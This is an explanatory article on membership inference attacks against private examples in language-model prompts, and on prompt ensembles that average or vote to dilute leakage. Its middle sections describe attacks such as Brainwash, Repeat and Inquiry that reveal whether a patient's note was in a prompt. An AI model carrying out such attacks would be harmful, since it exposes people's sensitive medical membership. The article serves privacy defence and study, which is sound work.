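# Empirical privacy without formal guarantees: why combining the outputs of many prompts can reduce membership leakage

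## Private examples in prompts, membership inference and differential privacy

A developer can adapt a large language model to a new task by putting a few worked examples in its prompt, the text it processes before each query. If the examples are private records, the model's answers can reveal whether a particular record was among them. Researchers call the attempt to find this out membership inference. One defence is a prompt ensemble, in which the developer spreads the private examples over many prompts, runs each query through all of them, and combines the answers by averaging or majority vote. Attacks that succeed against a single prompt often do little better than guessing against an ensemble, but there is no proof that other attacks will also fail.

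Suppose an HIV clinic wants to sort patient notes into "urgent" and "routine". Its staff correctly label four of their own patients' notes and put them in the prompt of a commercial language model. The clinic then sells other practices access to the resulting classifier. None of the notes mentions HIV. One describes a 38-year-old with fatigue, night sweats and recent weight loss, and is labeled "urgent".

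### How a prompt carries private data

The clinic is using in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, compared prompts with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters stayed fixed, and larger models gained more from the examples. Developers now tend to use fewer examples. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual number at eight or fewer, because further examples add little. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for doctors, recommends two to five. Its sample prompt has three one-line case descriptions, each with a diagnosis, followed by a fourth case with no diagnosis.

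When another practice submits a note, the clinic's server joins an instruction, the four labelled notes and the new note into one text. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the server reads the probabilities of "urgent" and "routine". The model itself doesn't change and may serve thousands of other customers, and only the prompt belongs to the clinic. The fixed model with that prompt is a *prompted model*, and the four notes are its *prompt examples*.

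Training data influences a model only through its parameters, whereas a prompt example is part of the input for every answer. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) suggest that this makes prompt examples easier to attack, and note that attacks on the training data of general-purpose models can perform close to random guessing.

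The clinic decides how much the buyer sees. The server might return both class probabilities, say 0.93 for "urgent" and 0.05 for "routine". (They need not add up to one, because the model also assigns some probability to other words.) Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) assumed this access in their experiments in *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning*. A more restrictive server returns only the label, and a service that summarises documents or answers questions returns free text. Wen and colleagues think real products rarely return probabilities, and they designed attacks that need only text. In one of them, the attacker submits the first three words of a sentence and measures how closely the model's continuation resembles the rest. Withholding the probabilities therefore removes the attacker's most convenient signal but leaves others available.

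### Why membership can be sensitive

An insurer might have a copy of the 38-year-old's note, perhaps from a referral letter. The symptoms in it fit many conditions. If the insurer can establish that the note was in the HIV clinic's prompt, it learns that this person was a patient there. That fact is private, even though the insurer already had the text of the note.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used much the same example for models trained on patient records. If the model concerns a disease, a record's presence in its training data can show that the patient has the disease. They also traced the problem to the older one of detecting an individual's data in a pool from statistics about the pool. In a well-known case from genetics, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing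 Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that they could tell whether a person's DNA was in a mixture, even when that person had contributed less than 0.1% of it. Their arrays measured a great many genetic markers at once, and shifts too small to notice in any one marker added up. Contributing only a small share of the total therefore does not by itself protect a person if an observer can see enough of the output.

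Some of what the classifier reveals is unrelated to membership. A buyer may learn from it that night sweats with weight loss usually count as urgent, and can apply that to patients who never visited the clinic. Shokri and colleagues observe that no useful model can avoid such inferences, because they hold for the whole population. Membership inference concerns what the prompted model reveals about its own examples beyond what it reveals about everybody.

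### A score and a threshold

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the attack as a game. In the clinic example, a referee tosses a coin and picks one of the four notes in the prompt (a *member*) if it lands heads, or a new note from the same kind of patients (a *non-member*) if it lands tails. The attacker receives the note with its correct label, may query the classifier, and must say whether the note is a member.

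In nearly all attacks, the attacker computes a score for the candidate and guesses "member" if the score exceeds a threshold. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes this design in general form. For attacks on prompts, a natural score is the probability that the prompted model gives to the candidate's correct label, which tends to be higher when the note and its label are already in the prompt.

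The threshold determines two rates. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker correctly identifies, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly labels as members. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. The table gives invented scores for eight notes, four of them in the prompt, and shows both rates when the threshold is just below each score.

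| Note | Score | In the prompt? | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | yes | 25% | 0% |
| B | 0.93 | yes | 50% | 0% |
| C | 0.88 | no | 50% | 25% |
| D | 0.81 | yes | 75% | 25% |
| E | 0.74 | no | 75% | 50% |
| F | 0.62 | yes | 100% | 50% |
| G | 0.55 | no | 100% | 75% |
| H | 0.40 | no | 100% | 100% |

Note C was never in the prompt, but it might describe an obvious emergency that any competent classifier would confidently mark "urgent". A *calibrated* attack allows for this by comparing each note's score with the score the same note would get if it were not in the prompt.

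The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every threshold. With these eight notes, it is a staircase that rises to a TPR of 50% while the FPR is still zero, then moves right by 25 points for each non-member and up by 25 for each member. The area under the curve is the AUROC. Here it consists of four strips of equal width, with heights of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, so the AUROC is 3.25 ÷ 4, or about 0.81.

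Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to pair a member with a non-member. Notes A and B each outscore all four non-members, D outscores three and F two, which makes 13 wins out of 16, or about 0.81. AUROC is thus the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and an attack that separates the groups perfectly gives 1. *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) reports an average AUROC of 0.84 for an attack on a GPT-3 model whose prompt contained a single example. The average is over 100 prompts, with each prompt's one member tested against 50 non-members.

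An attacker with many candidates to test cares more about the left-hand end of the curve, where the FPR is low. Suppose the insurer holds 10,000 notes, four of which were in the prompt. At an FPR of 10%, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 patients to catch at most four. At 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about ten. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1%. This figure can be obscured in the AUROC, which averages over all thresholds.

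The TPR at zero FPR in the table is 50%, but it is based on only four non-members, and one more high-scoring non-member would change it. Measuring an FPR of 0.1% requires at least a thousand non-members. The TPR is also coarse when there are few members. In the 2024 experiments by Duan and colleagues, each prompt held four examples, so the TPR for any one prompt could move only in steps of 25 percentage points, and the averages over 50 prompts had large standard deviations.

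### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, introduced in 2006, is a condition on the system itself, defined without reference to any particular attack. The US Census Bureau and large technology companies use it, and the American standards agency NIST has issued guidelines for evaluating organisations' claims about it.

Let M be the whole randomised procedure that turns a set of private examples into what the user sees. Call two data sets D and D′ neighbours if they differ in one example. The clinic's four notes are one such set, and the same notes with somebody else's in place of the 38-year-old's are its neighbour. In the standard definition, as Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, state it, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

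Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The multiplier is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, about 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 148 for ε = 5. The guarantee means little unless δ is also small. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) note in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* that a system which published one of its n records at random would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n. With δ = 1/4, the clinic could therefore publish one patient's note in full and still satisfy the definition. In practice, people choose a δ far below 1/n.

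The limit on attacks follows in one step. Fix the 38-year-old's note, and let S be the set of outputs on which an attacker would say "member". If the note is in the prompt, the probability of landing in S is the attacker's TPR. If another note has taken its place, that probability is the FPR. The definition then reads

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who tolerates an FPR of 1% can identify the note at most 2.7% of the time. With ε = 5, the limit at that FPR is above 100% and so rules nothing out, but at an FPR of 0.1% the TPR must still be below 15%. Kairouz and colleagues also proved the converse, that a system is differentially private if every test on every pair of neighbours satisfies the corresponding limits on both kinds of error. They also show that if each answer is (ε, δ)-private, then k answers together are at least (kε, kδ)-private, so a buyer who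 sends many queries faces a weaker limit.

The TPR and FPR in the table were shares of a group of notes. In this inequality, as Aerni and colleagues stress, they are probabilities for a fixed data set and a fixed target, and they come only from random choices made by the system and the attacker. The limit therefore protects the most unusual patient as much as the typical one. It also holds whatever the notes contain because, as Sarwate and colleagues put it, differential privacy is a property of the algorithm, independent of the data.

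A differential privacy bound covers all attacks, including those not yet invented, provided that the clinic runs the system the proof describes. An AUROC near 0.5 shows only that the attacks tried did little better than chance on the data used. A successful attack can count against a claimed guarantee by putting a lower bound on ε. Suppose an attack distinguishes two neighbouring data sets with a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 1%. If δ is zero, ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) calls such a result, when the statistics support it, a "witnessed lower bound on the privacy loss". A failed attack does not give an upper bound, because a better attack may succeed. Aerni and colleagues, for example, re-examined five defences that rested on failed attacks and found that the original evaluations had understated the leakage by an order of magnitude.

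A theorem that guarantees privacy can still be too weak to be useful. Aerni and colleagues mention deployments with ε around 50, where e^ε has 22 digits and the inequality rules out almost no measurable attack. For such a system, the results of strong attacks are again a better guide to practical risk. Prompt ensembles that only average or vote have no privacy theorem at all. Duan and colleagues, who proposed them as a defence for prompt examples, acknowledge that their approach "does not provide rigorous privacy guarantees".

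## Why a single prompt gives its examples away

Suppose the insurer submits the 38-year-old's note to the clinic's classifier and gets back a probability of 0.93 for "urgent". If the prompt had contained another patient's note instead of this one, the same query might have returned 0.80. (Both numbers are invented.) The attack depends on this difference of 0.13, which a prompt ensemble is meant to shrink.

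The difference arises because a language model predicts each token from all the text before it. When the insurer submits a note that is already in the prompt, the model's input contains the same description twice, and the first copy is followed by its correct label. Repeated passages usually continue the same way, and models learn this in training, so the probability of "urgent" goes up. For a new note, only examples that resemble it raise that probability.

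How far the probability can rise depends on where it started. A note describing an obvious heart attack might score 0.99 without being in the prompt, so including it can raise the probability by at most 0.01. The probability can rise much more for a note that the model would otherwise misclassify.

### The attack on GPT-2

Duan and colleagues presented their attack on prompt examples at a workshop in 2023. They used GPT2-xl, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, because access to GPT-3 cost too much. They gave it four classification tasks. In sst2 the model labels film-review sentences as positive or negative, in agnews it sorts news articles into four topics, and in trec it sorts questions into six types. In cb it decides whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither.

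For each task, the researchers built 1,000 prompts with four labelled examples each and measured the model's accuracy with each prompt on validation data. They kept the 50 best prompts that had no examples in common. A careful developer would do something similar, because accuracy varies a lot with the choice of examples.

They then attacked the prompts one at a time. The four examples in the prompt were the members, and the task's remaining training examples were the non-members. They scored each candidate by the probability the model gave its correct label. On sst2, the AUROC averaged 0.72 over the 50 prompts. They point out that the strongest attack on ordinary classifiers reached the same AUROC on a standard image dataset, but required training 256 extra models. The attack on prompts needs one query per candidate.

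The table shows how many members the attack found at false positive rates of 0.1% and 1%. Guessing would find the same percentages of members. The last three columns show fine-tuned models for comparison.

| Task | Prompt: TPR at FPR 0.1% | Prompt: TPR at FPR 1% | Fine-tuned: TPR at FPR 0.1% | Fine-tuned: TPR at FPR 1% | Examples used in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agnews | 22.2% | 43.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 512 |
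| cb | 27.2% | 38.2% | 5.1% | 11.1% | 16 |
| sst2 | 13.7% | 22.5% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 5,536 |
| trec | 1.9% | 4.9% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 32 |

The cb task has only 250 training examples, too few to measure an FPR of 0.1%, so its 27.2% is roughly the share of members found before the first non-member is wrongly identified as a member. Poor accuracy evidently doesn't have to mean high leakage, since GPT-2 was least accurate on trec, where even the best prompts scored between 40% and 59%, yet the trec examples leaked least.

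Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters on labelled examples. Duan and colleagues adjusted only GPT-2's last layer and a small classifier on top of it, using enough examples to roughly match the accuracy of the prompts. On sst2 even the whole training set was not enough, so they chose weaker prompts for the comparison. On every task, at an FPR of 0.1%, the attack found at least five times as many members in the prompts as in the fine-tuned models.

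In this comparison, accuracy is held fixed but the number of examples varies. On cb and trec, where fine-tuning used 16 and 32 examples, the ratio is between five and seven. It is about 70 on sst2, where fine-tuning used thousands of examples, and over 200 on agnews, where it used hundreds. Fine-tuning therefore probably looks safer partly because each example was one of many. At an FPR of 10% on trec, the order reverses, and the attack finds 25.8% of the fine-tuning examples and 22.1% of the prompt examples. The experiment also doesn't show how prompting compares with methods that adjust more of a model, or with the fine-tuning of current models.

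These numbers are all dated now, but they show that the signal exists and that a very simple attack can use it. The same attack did little better than guessing against the paper's ensembles.

### Attacks that need only the text

An obvious first defence is to stop returning probabilities. Wen and colleagues tested whether this is enough, using GPT2-XL, 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and Vicuna, and the commercial model GPT-3.5. In each of 500 trials, they built a new prompt and tested one member and one non-member. They report the attacker's *advantage*, which is twice the accuracy minus one. Random guessing gives 0%, and an advantage of 95% means that 97.5% of the guesses were right.

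With one example in the prompt, their four attacks did as follows:

- **Gap.** The attacker says "member" whenever the model gets the candidate right. The best advantage was 54.4%, on GPT2-XL. On GPT-3.5 it was close to zero, because that model usually answers correctly anyway.
- **Inquiry.** The attacker asks the model whether it has seen the sentence before. This gave an advantage of 75.0% on LLaMA with news articles, but it too was close to guessing on GPT-3.5.
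- **Repeat.** The attacker has the model complete the candidate's opening words. Models sometimes reproduce a prompt example word for word, and on GPT2-XL and GPT-3.5 this was usually the strongest attack.
- **Brainwash.** The attacker presents the candidate with a wrong label, again and again, until the model gives the wrong label too. Members take more repetitions. The advantage was above 95% on LLaMA for two of the three tasks.

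Brainwash matters most for the clinic, because it works even if the server returns only "urgent" or "routine". Wen and colleagues studied it in models whose probabilities they could see. Each mislabelled copy lowered the probability of the correct label, which fell quickly for non-members and more slowly for members. The number of copies needed to change the answer is therefore a rough measure of the confidence that the server does not return.

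The attack requires the attacker to be able to show the model many copies of the candidate. Kulkarni and colleagues note that long texts can fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, before the answer changes. A server that handles each note separately and limits its length would make Brainwash harder to carry out.

An attacker can also combine methods. Wen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the similarity score from Repeat and the repetition count from Brainwash, and 100 samples were enough to train it. In one case, the two attacks had advantages of 73.0% and 67.8% separately, and 81.2% together.

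Telling the model not to mention or allude to the examples was a weak defence. With that instruction, Inquiry became less effective on one task, Brainwash barely changed, and Repeat sometimes got stronger. Having GPT-3.5 rewrite each answer weakened Repeat on every task, but this doesn't help the clinic, because its answer is a single word that can't be reworded without changing its meaning.

Model updates did not steadily reduce leakage either. Of four GPT-3.5 versions released between March 2023 and January 2024, none was the safest against all four attacks. With one example in the prompt, Brainwash and Inquiry became less effective and then more effective again in the last version, while Repeat worked better on the later versions than on the earlier ones. A provider's update can therefore change how exposed the clinic's patients are, even if the clinic changes nothing.

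There is some evidence that language models newer than those of 2023 also leak membership through labels alone. In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) turned records from a German credit dataset into text, put them in prompts and ran a version of the Brainwash attack. The AUROC was 0.74 on Google's Gemini and 0.73 on the open model OLMo. These results come from one attack on one dataset.

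Models can also leak their examples when they generate data instead of classifying it. *Risk In Context* (2025) examines models that receive real table rows in their prompt and produce synthetic rows from them. With Llama 3.3 70B, the TPR at an FPR of 1% was up to 54% higher than with the safest conventional generator in the comparison, and GPT-4o-mini was also among the leakier systems. Because the task is not classification, these figures can't be compared with those of Duan or Wen.

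### What makes an example easier to detect

Duan and colleagues compared GPT2-xl with a version of GPT-2 less than a tenth of its size. To keep accuracy similar, they picked prompts for the larger model that did about as well as the best prompts for the smaller one. The smaller model leaked more. They attribute this to the larger model generalising better from a few examples, which makes it treat those examples more like new inputs.

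Extrapolating this to current models would be risky. Both models belong to one old family, and the GPT-3 prompts with a single example gave an average AUROC of 0.84, which shows that a much larger model can leak badly. Li, Flemings and colleagues, in *Evaluating Privacy Leakage From In-Context Learning*, list model size among the factors that can worsen leakage. They propose a measure called ICLInf, which draws on counterfactual influence (how much the output would change if a given example were absent) and on a form of differential privacy analysis based on the actual data instead of the worst case. For one family of prompting methods with a differential privacy guarantee, they found that ICLInf gave a tight check on the privacy loss up to ε = 10.

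The number of examples has a clearer effect. When Wen and colleagues increased it from one to six, the Repeat and Brainwash attacks both became less effective, whether the target was the first example or the last. Adding examples to a single prompt thus mildly dilutes the leakage from each. The attacks weakened more against the first example, probably because later examples came between it and the query.

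An example's position in the prompt also affects how much it leaks. With six examples in a GPT-3.5 prompt, the attacker's advantage was 27.6% against the first and 21.6% against the third. On LLaMA, the Brainwash attack worked best against the last example, next best against the first and worst against the third. Li and colleagues also name position as a factor, along with what the model already learned in training (its parametric knowledge). A developer could put the most sensitive record in the middle, but Wen and colleagues warn that this might make the classifier less useful, and the record would still leak. Kulkarni and colleagues consider examples chosen at random less vulnerable than those the server retrieves to suit each query.

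All of this concerns typical examples, but a calibrated attack can measure how exposed a particular record is. The most detailed recent measurements of this kind come from *tabular foundation models*, which take a table of labelled rows as context and predict the labels of new rows without further training. These models use private examples in the same way that language models do, and running them with thousands of different contexts takes little compute.

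Wahdany and colleagues attacked one such model, TabPFN, on five datasets. For each target record, they assembled 128 contexts from similar data, half of them containing the target. They recorded the model's confidence in the correct label for each context, then fitted one bell curve to the scores with the target present and another to the scores with it absent. A candidate's final score was the logarithm of the ratio between the two curves at the confidence the attacker observed. This calibrated attack had a mean AUROC of 0.73. Ranking records by the model's loss, which is equivalent to ranking by the probability of the correct label as Duan and colleagues did, gave only 0.55.

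The same record-by-record calibration should be practical against prompts. The insurer could rent the same commercial language model, write prompts from its own notes, and run them with and without the 38-year-old's note. This takes only extra queries, while calibrating an attack on training data requires training many models. Duan and colleagues did not calibrate their attack, so their 0.72 for GPT-2 may understate what a better attacker could achieve.

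Leakage from TabPFN varied widely between datasets. The calibrated attack had an AUROC of 0.60 on records of blood donors and 0.98 on a dataset of vehicles. Datasets with more columns tended to leak more, which Wahdany and colleagues attributed to the richer information about each record in the model's outputs. Large tables could still leak. A table of 48,842 people gave an AUROC of 0.58, but one with 38,474 rows of electricity data gave 0.71. If the attacker could also insert 20 mislabelled copies of the target into the context, the mean AUROC over the five original datasets rose from 0.73 to 0.96.

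Individual records within one dataset can differ just as much. Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, tested two newer models, TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, on 1,014 clinical records about health risks in pregnancy. They drew 4,000 contexts of 507 records each, with every record in exactly half of them, so they could estimate how accurately an attacker could tell whether each record was present. For the most exposed records, the estimated accuracy approached 100%, even though each shared its context with 506 others.

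None of the language-model experiments above measured exposure this way. Duan and colleagues averaged over prompts, and Wen and colleagues averaged over randomly drawn examples. Those results could show a moderate average even if an attacker could identify a few patients' notes almost every time.

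## How averaging and voting dilute one example

Suppose the clinic's staff label another 60 notes and divide all 64 among 16 prompts, four to a prompt. When another practice submits a note, the server runs it through each prompt and combines the 16 answers into one. The 38-year-old's note is in only one of the prompts, so 15 of the 16 answers are the same as they would be without it.

### The two rules

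Duan and colleagues tested two ways of combining the answers, which they call Avg-Ens and Vote-Ens. Both use K prompts that have no examples in common. Write y_k(x) for the label probabilities that prompt k gives for a query x. Averaging returns

ȳ(x) = (1/K) · (y_1(x) + y_2(x) + … + y_K(x)).

For voting, let n_v(x) be the number of prompts that give label v the highest probability. The server returns

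the label v with the largest n_v(x).

If 11 prompts favour "urgent" and five favour "routine", the buyer gets "urgent". Neither averaging nor voting adds noise or requires training. Each query takes K runs of the model, although the server can process them as a batch.

Duan and colleagues contrast prompt ensembles with an earlier ensemble defence for small image and table classifiers. That system searches its whole training set at query time to find which of its models were not trained on the submitted record. A prompt ensemble instead queries every prompt, including the one that contains the submitted record, and relies on the other prompts to dilute that prompt's influence.

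Free text is harder to combine, because two prompts rarely produce the same sentence. Kulkarni and colleagues adapted voting to a system that answers questions about documents. For each query, the server retrieves k × m similar examples and divides them among m prompts. It collects the m answers, picks out their most frequent words, and asks the model for a final answer based on those words. A word that appears only because one prompt contains the candidate is unlikely to be among the most frequent.

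### How far one example can move the answer

Replacing the 38-year-old's note changes the output of one prompt. A probability can't move by more than 1, so the average can't move by more than 1/K, which is 0.0625 for 16 prompts. The actual change is usually much smaller. In the earlier example, the note raised the probability of "urgent" from 0.80 to 0.93 in its own prompt, so the average rose by 0.13 ÷ 16, or about 0.008. In privacy research, the *sensitivity* of a computation is the largest change that replacing one example can cause. An example that appeared in three prompts could move the average by up to 3/K.

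Under voting, the same replacement can change at most one vote, and often it changes none. A prompt that gives "urgent" a probability of 0.80 already votes for "urgent", so the rise to 0.93 does not affect the vote. But voting can magnify a small change when a prompt is nearly undecided. If the note raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.49 to 0.51 and that is enough to overtake "routine", the share of votes for "urgent" rises by 0.0625, while the average would have risen by only 0.00125.

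An attacker can see one changed vote directly only if the server publishes the vote count. Duan and colleagues assumed it does and used the share of votes for the correct label, n_l/K, as the attack score. If the server returns only the winning label, one example can change the result only when the vote is nearly tied. When one prompt switches sides, the lead changes by two, so among 16 prompts one example can change the label only if the split is 8–8 or 9–7.

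Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved a general version of this to protect classifiers against poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. They trained separate networks on disjoint parts of the data and took a vote. The winning label is guaranteed to stay the same if the number of examples the attacker inserts or removes is at most half the winner's lead, rounded down, with a small correction for how the system breaks ties. A replacement counts as two changes, because the old and new examples may belong to different parts. The protection depends heavily on the task. For at least half of the test images, the guarantee covered more than 500 insertions or deletions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs.

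Their proof also requires an example's place to depend only on the example itself, so they assign each one with a hash function, a fixed calculation on its contents. If the clinic instead sorted its notes by date and distributed them in order, removing one note would move every later note along one place, and most of the 16 answers could change. Duan and colleagues' selection of prompts by accuracy raises a similar problem, because replacing one example could change which prompts they chose. The 1/K limit therefore strictly applies only once the prompts are fixed.

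Near-ties are also a problem when the server averages probabilities but returns only the top label. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, stress that stable probabilities don't guarantee a stable label. If the averages are 0.501 and 0.499, shifting 0.002 from the first to the second would reverse the answer.

The remedy is to return every label that a small change in the probabilities could put clearly in front, with a tolerance controlling how readily labels are included. With two labels, the rule returns both if their probabilities differ by less than about 0.7 times the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the clinic would answer "urgent or routine" if the averages were 0.52 and 0.47.

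This makes the classifier more trustworthy but does less for privacy. Soloff and colleagues count two answers as consistent if they share at least one label. By that standard, "urgent" and "urgent or routine" agree, but an attacker can easily tell them apart. There are still thresholds at which a tiny change in the probabilities adds a label to the set or drops one.

### Uneven weights

The 1/K limit applies when every prompt has equal weight. A developer might instead give more accurate prompts more weight. If prompt k has weight a_k, and the weights add up to one, an example in that prompt can move the result by up to a_k.

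Suppose the clinic gives one prompt a weight of 0.85 and the other 15 a weight of 0.01 each. If the 38-year-old's note is in the favoured prompt, it moves the result by 0.85 × 0.13, or about 0.11, nearly as much as with no ensemble. If the note is in one of the other prompts, it moves the result by about 0.001. The four patients in the favoured prompt lose almost all their protection, and the other 60 gain some.

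Using only the most accurate prompt is the extreme case of weighted averaging, with that prompt given a weight of 1. Duan and colleagues left both methods out of their experiments for this reason. Earlier research had proposed them to improve accuracy, and its weighted averages were concentrated on a single prompt.

Changing the weights over time is also risky. *Statistical Privacy* (Breutigam and Reischuk, 2025) analyses exact answers to database queries and allows only queries that treat all records alike. Otherwise an attacker could request a weighted sum twice, changing one record's weight slightly the second time, and work out that record's value from the difference. A clinic that regularly re-tuned its weights could give a persistent attacker a similar opportunity.

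### What an attacker can detect

A shift of 0.008 is small, but an attacker can still detect it if nothing else moves the score by more. Averaging also makes the rest of the score steadier. A simple model helps to separate these two effects, though it is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

The attacker's score is the averaged probability of the candidate's correct label. Three things make it vary:

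- **Membership.** If the candidate is in a prompt, the probability in that prompt rises by a fixed amount g.
- **Difficulty.** Some notes are easier to label than others in every prompt. This part of the score has a standard deviation of σ_b across notes.
- **The other examples in the prompts.** Each prompt's particular selection of notes pushes the probability up or down a little. These pushes are independent and have a standard deviation of σ_w.

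Averaging over K prompts divides the membership shift by K. It reduces the standard deviation of the prompts' pushes only by √K, because independent errors partly cancel. It does nothing to difficulty, since an ambiguous note is ambiguous in all the prompts. The gap between the average member and the average non-member, measured in standard deviations of the score, is then

separation = (g/K) ÷ √(σ_b² + σ_w²/K).

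If the variations follow bell curves, the difference between a random member's score and a random non-member's does too, with twice the variance of one score. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(separation/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

If g = 0.2, σ_b = 0.2 and σ_w = 0.1, the separation with one prompt is 0.2 ÷ √0.05, or 0.89, and the AUROC is 0.74. With 16 prompts, the shift falls to 0.0125 while the standard deviation of the score is still 0.20, so the separation is 0.06 and the AUROC is 0.52. An experimenter who ran this attack would probably conclude that the ensemble works.

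A calibrated attacker allows for the note's difficulty. In the ideal case, it knows this exactly and subtracts it, so that σ_b drops out of the formula:

separation = g ÷ (σ_w · √K).

The AUROC is now 0.92 with one prompt and 0.64 with 16. Averaging over K prompts divides the shift by K, but it also reduces some of the variation that hides the shift from this attacker, so the protection grows only with the square root of K. The clinic would need roughly 1,000 prompts, or 4,000 notes, to bring the calibrated attack's AUROC down to 0.52.

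If the attacker also knows what the other 15 prompts return for the candidate, it can subtract those outputs from the total and recover the output of the remaining prompt. The AUROC then returns to 0.92, the value for a single prompt, so the ensemble no longer reduces leakage. Some uncertainty remains because the attacker doesn't know the three other notes in that prompt. If it knows those as well, it can run the prompt with the candidate and again with the note that would otherwise be there. It can then calculate the two averages the server could return and check which one it receives, which raises the AUROC to 1.00.

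| Prompts (K) | Uncalibrated attacker | Calibrated attacker | Attacker who knows all the other private notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The last column assumes that the server returns enough decimal places and that the model gives the same output every time. With 16 prompts, two decimal places are enough, because the possible averages differ by 0.0125. With 64 prompts, they differ by 0.003, so rounding to two places would often hide the difference.

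Dilution looks more effective against the calibrated attacker at a low false positive rate than it does from these AUROCs. At a 1% false positive rate, the calibrated attack finds 37% of members with one prompt and 3.4% with 16. The 3.4% is still more than three times the 1% that guessing would find.

The model's bell curves are only an approximation, because real probabilities stop at 0 and 1. The shift g is larger for some notes than for others, so the most exposed patients would be worse off than the table shows. No real attacker knows a note's difficulty exactly, so the calibrated column is too pessimistic for the values chosen. Different values would change every figure in the first two columns, but Wahdany and colleagues did find a gap like the one between those columns when they attacked TabPFN with and without calibration.

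### Protection from the attacker's uncertainty

With 16 prompts, the server sends the same number to every attacker in the table. One attacker can learn almost nothing about membership from it, while another can determine membership with certainty. The attacker's uncertainty about the note's difficulty and about the other 63 notes protects the patient.

Cryptographers studied this kind of protection long before prompting. In *Noiseless Database Privacy*, Bhaskar, Bhowmick and colleagues (2011) asked when a database can give exact answers and still hide individual records. Their most extreme example is a database of random bits that reveals only whether the number of ones is odd or even. This answer reveals nothing about any single bit to someone who knows none of them, but someone who knows all but one can deduce the last. The output is perfectly private by their standard, yet it fails differential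 privacy for every finite ε.

They also proved results for sums, which are closer to a prompt ensemble. An exact sum of n values protects each record better as n grows, if the records are independent and meet some technical conditions. If the attacker already knows a fraction of the records, the guarantee is the same as for a database containing only the rest.

The illustrative model behaves the same way, and the protection weakens gradually as the attacker learns more of the other prompts' outputs. A calibrated attacker that knows the outputs of eight of the 15 other prompts faces the same uncertainty as with an eight-prompt ensemble, and its AUROC rises from 0.64 to 0.69. If it knows 12, its AUROC is 0.76, the same as for an ensemble of four.

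Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci's *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023) comes closest to a published version of the calculation. They study neural network training, in which each example produces a gradient (a list of suggested adjustments to the model's parameters) and the trainer averages the gradients of a batch. Their attacker sees the exact average and knows how gradients are generally distributed, but doesn't know the other examples in the batch. For large batches and many parameters, they showed that the best attack amounts to telling apart two bell curves, as in the simple model. Under further simplifying assumptions, the separation between the curves grows no faster than √(d/n), where n is the number of examples in the batch and d is the number of values in each gradient.

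The n in this formula has the same effect as K has on the calibrated attacker. An attacker can compensate for averaging by observing more numbers, which increases d, as Homer and colleagues did with genetic markers. The clinic returns only two probabilities per query, but the insurer can submit many variations of the same note. How much the insurer gains depends on how independent the answers are. When Leemann and colleagues let their attacker see five training steps instead of one, it gained little, because each step mostly repeated the information in the one before.

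Their results include an image classifier that needed no added noise to keep the separation below 0.86, a level they consider reasonable. By the formula above, a separation of 0.86 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.73. Unusual examples can stand out much more, because a single extreme gradient can shift an average by any amount. A prompt ensemble is safer in this respect, because each example can contribute at most 1/K.

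Leemann and colleagues recommend their weaker standard where outsiders can't access the data, such as records that only trusted hospital staff can see. In the clinic's case, a former employee may remember some of the notes, and an insurer may have received copies of many of them. Breutigam and Reischuk's definition allows for attackers with this kind of partial knowledge. The attacker knows the distribution that each record comes from, and for some records that distribution can be a single value, which means the attacker knows the record. Differential privacy corresponds to the extreme case in which the attacker knows every record except the target. Breutigam and Reischuk proved their results only for a single query and left repeated queries for later work.

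This kind of protection is weakest against repeated queries. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that two carefully crafted queries to the same database can destroy it completely. *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy* (2011) warns more generally that any definition of privacy based on the attacker's uncertainty appears to fail when a system publishes several results from the same data. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) calls assumptions about an attacker's knowledge "very brittle", because someone may release more information later.

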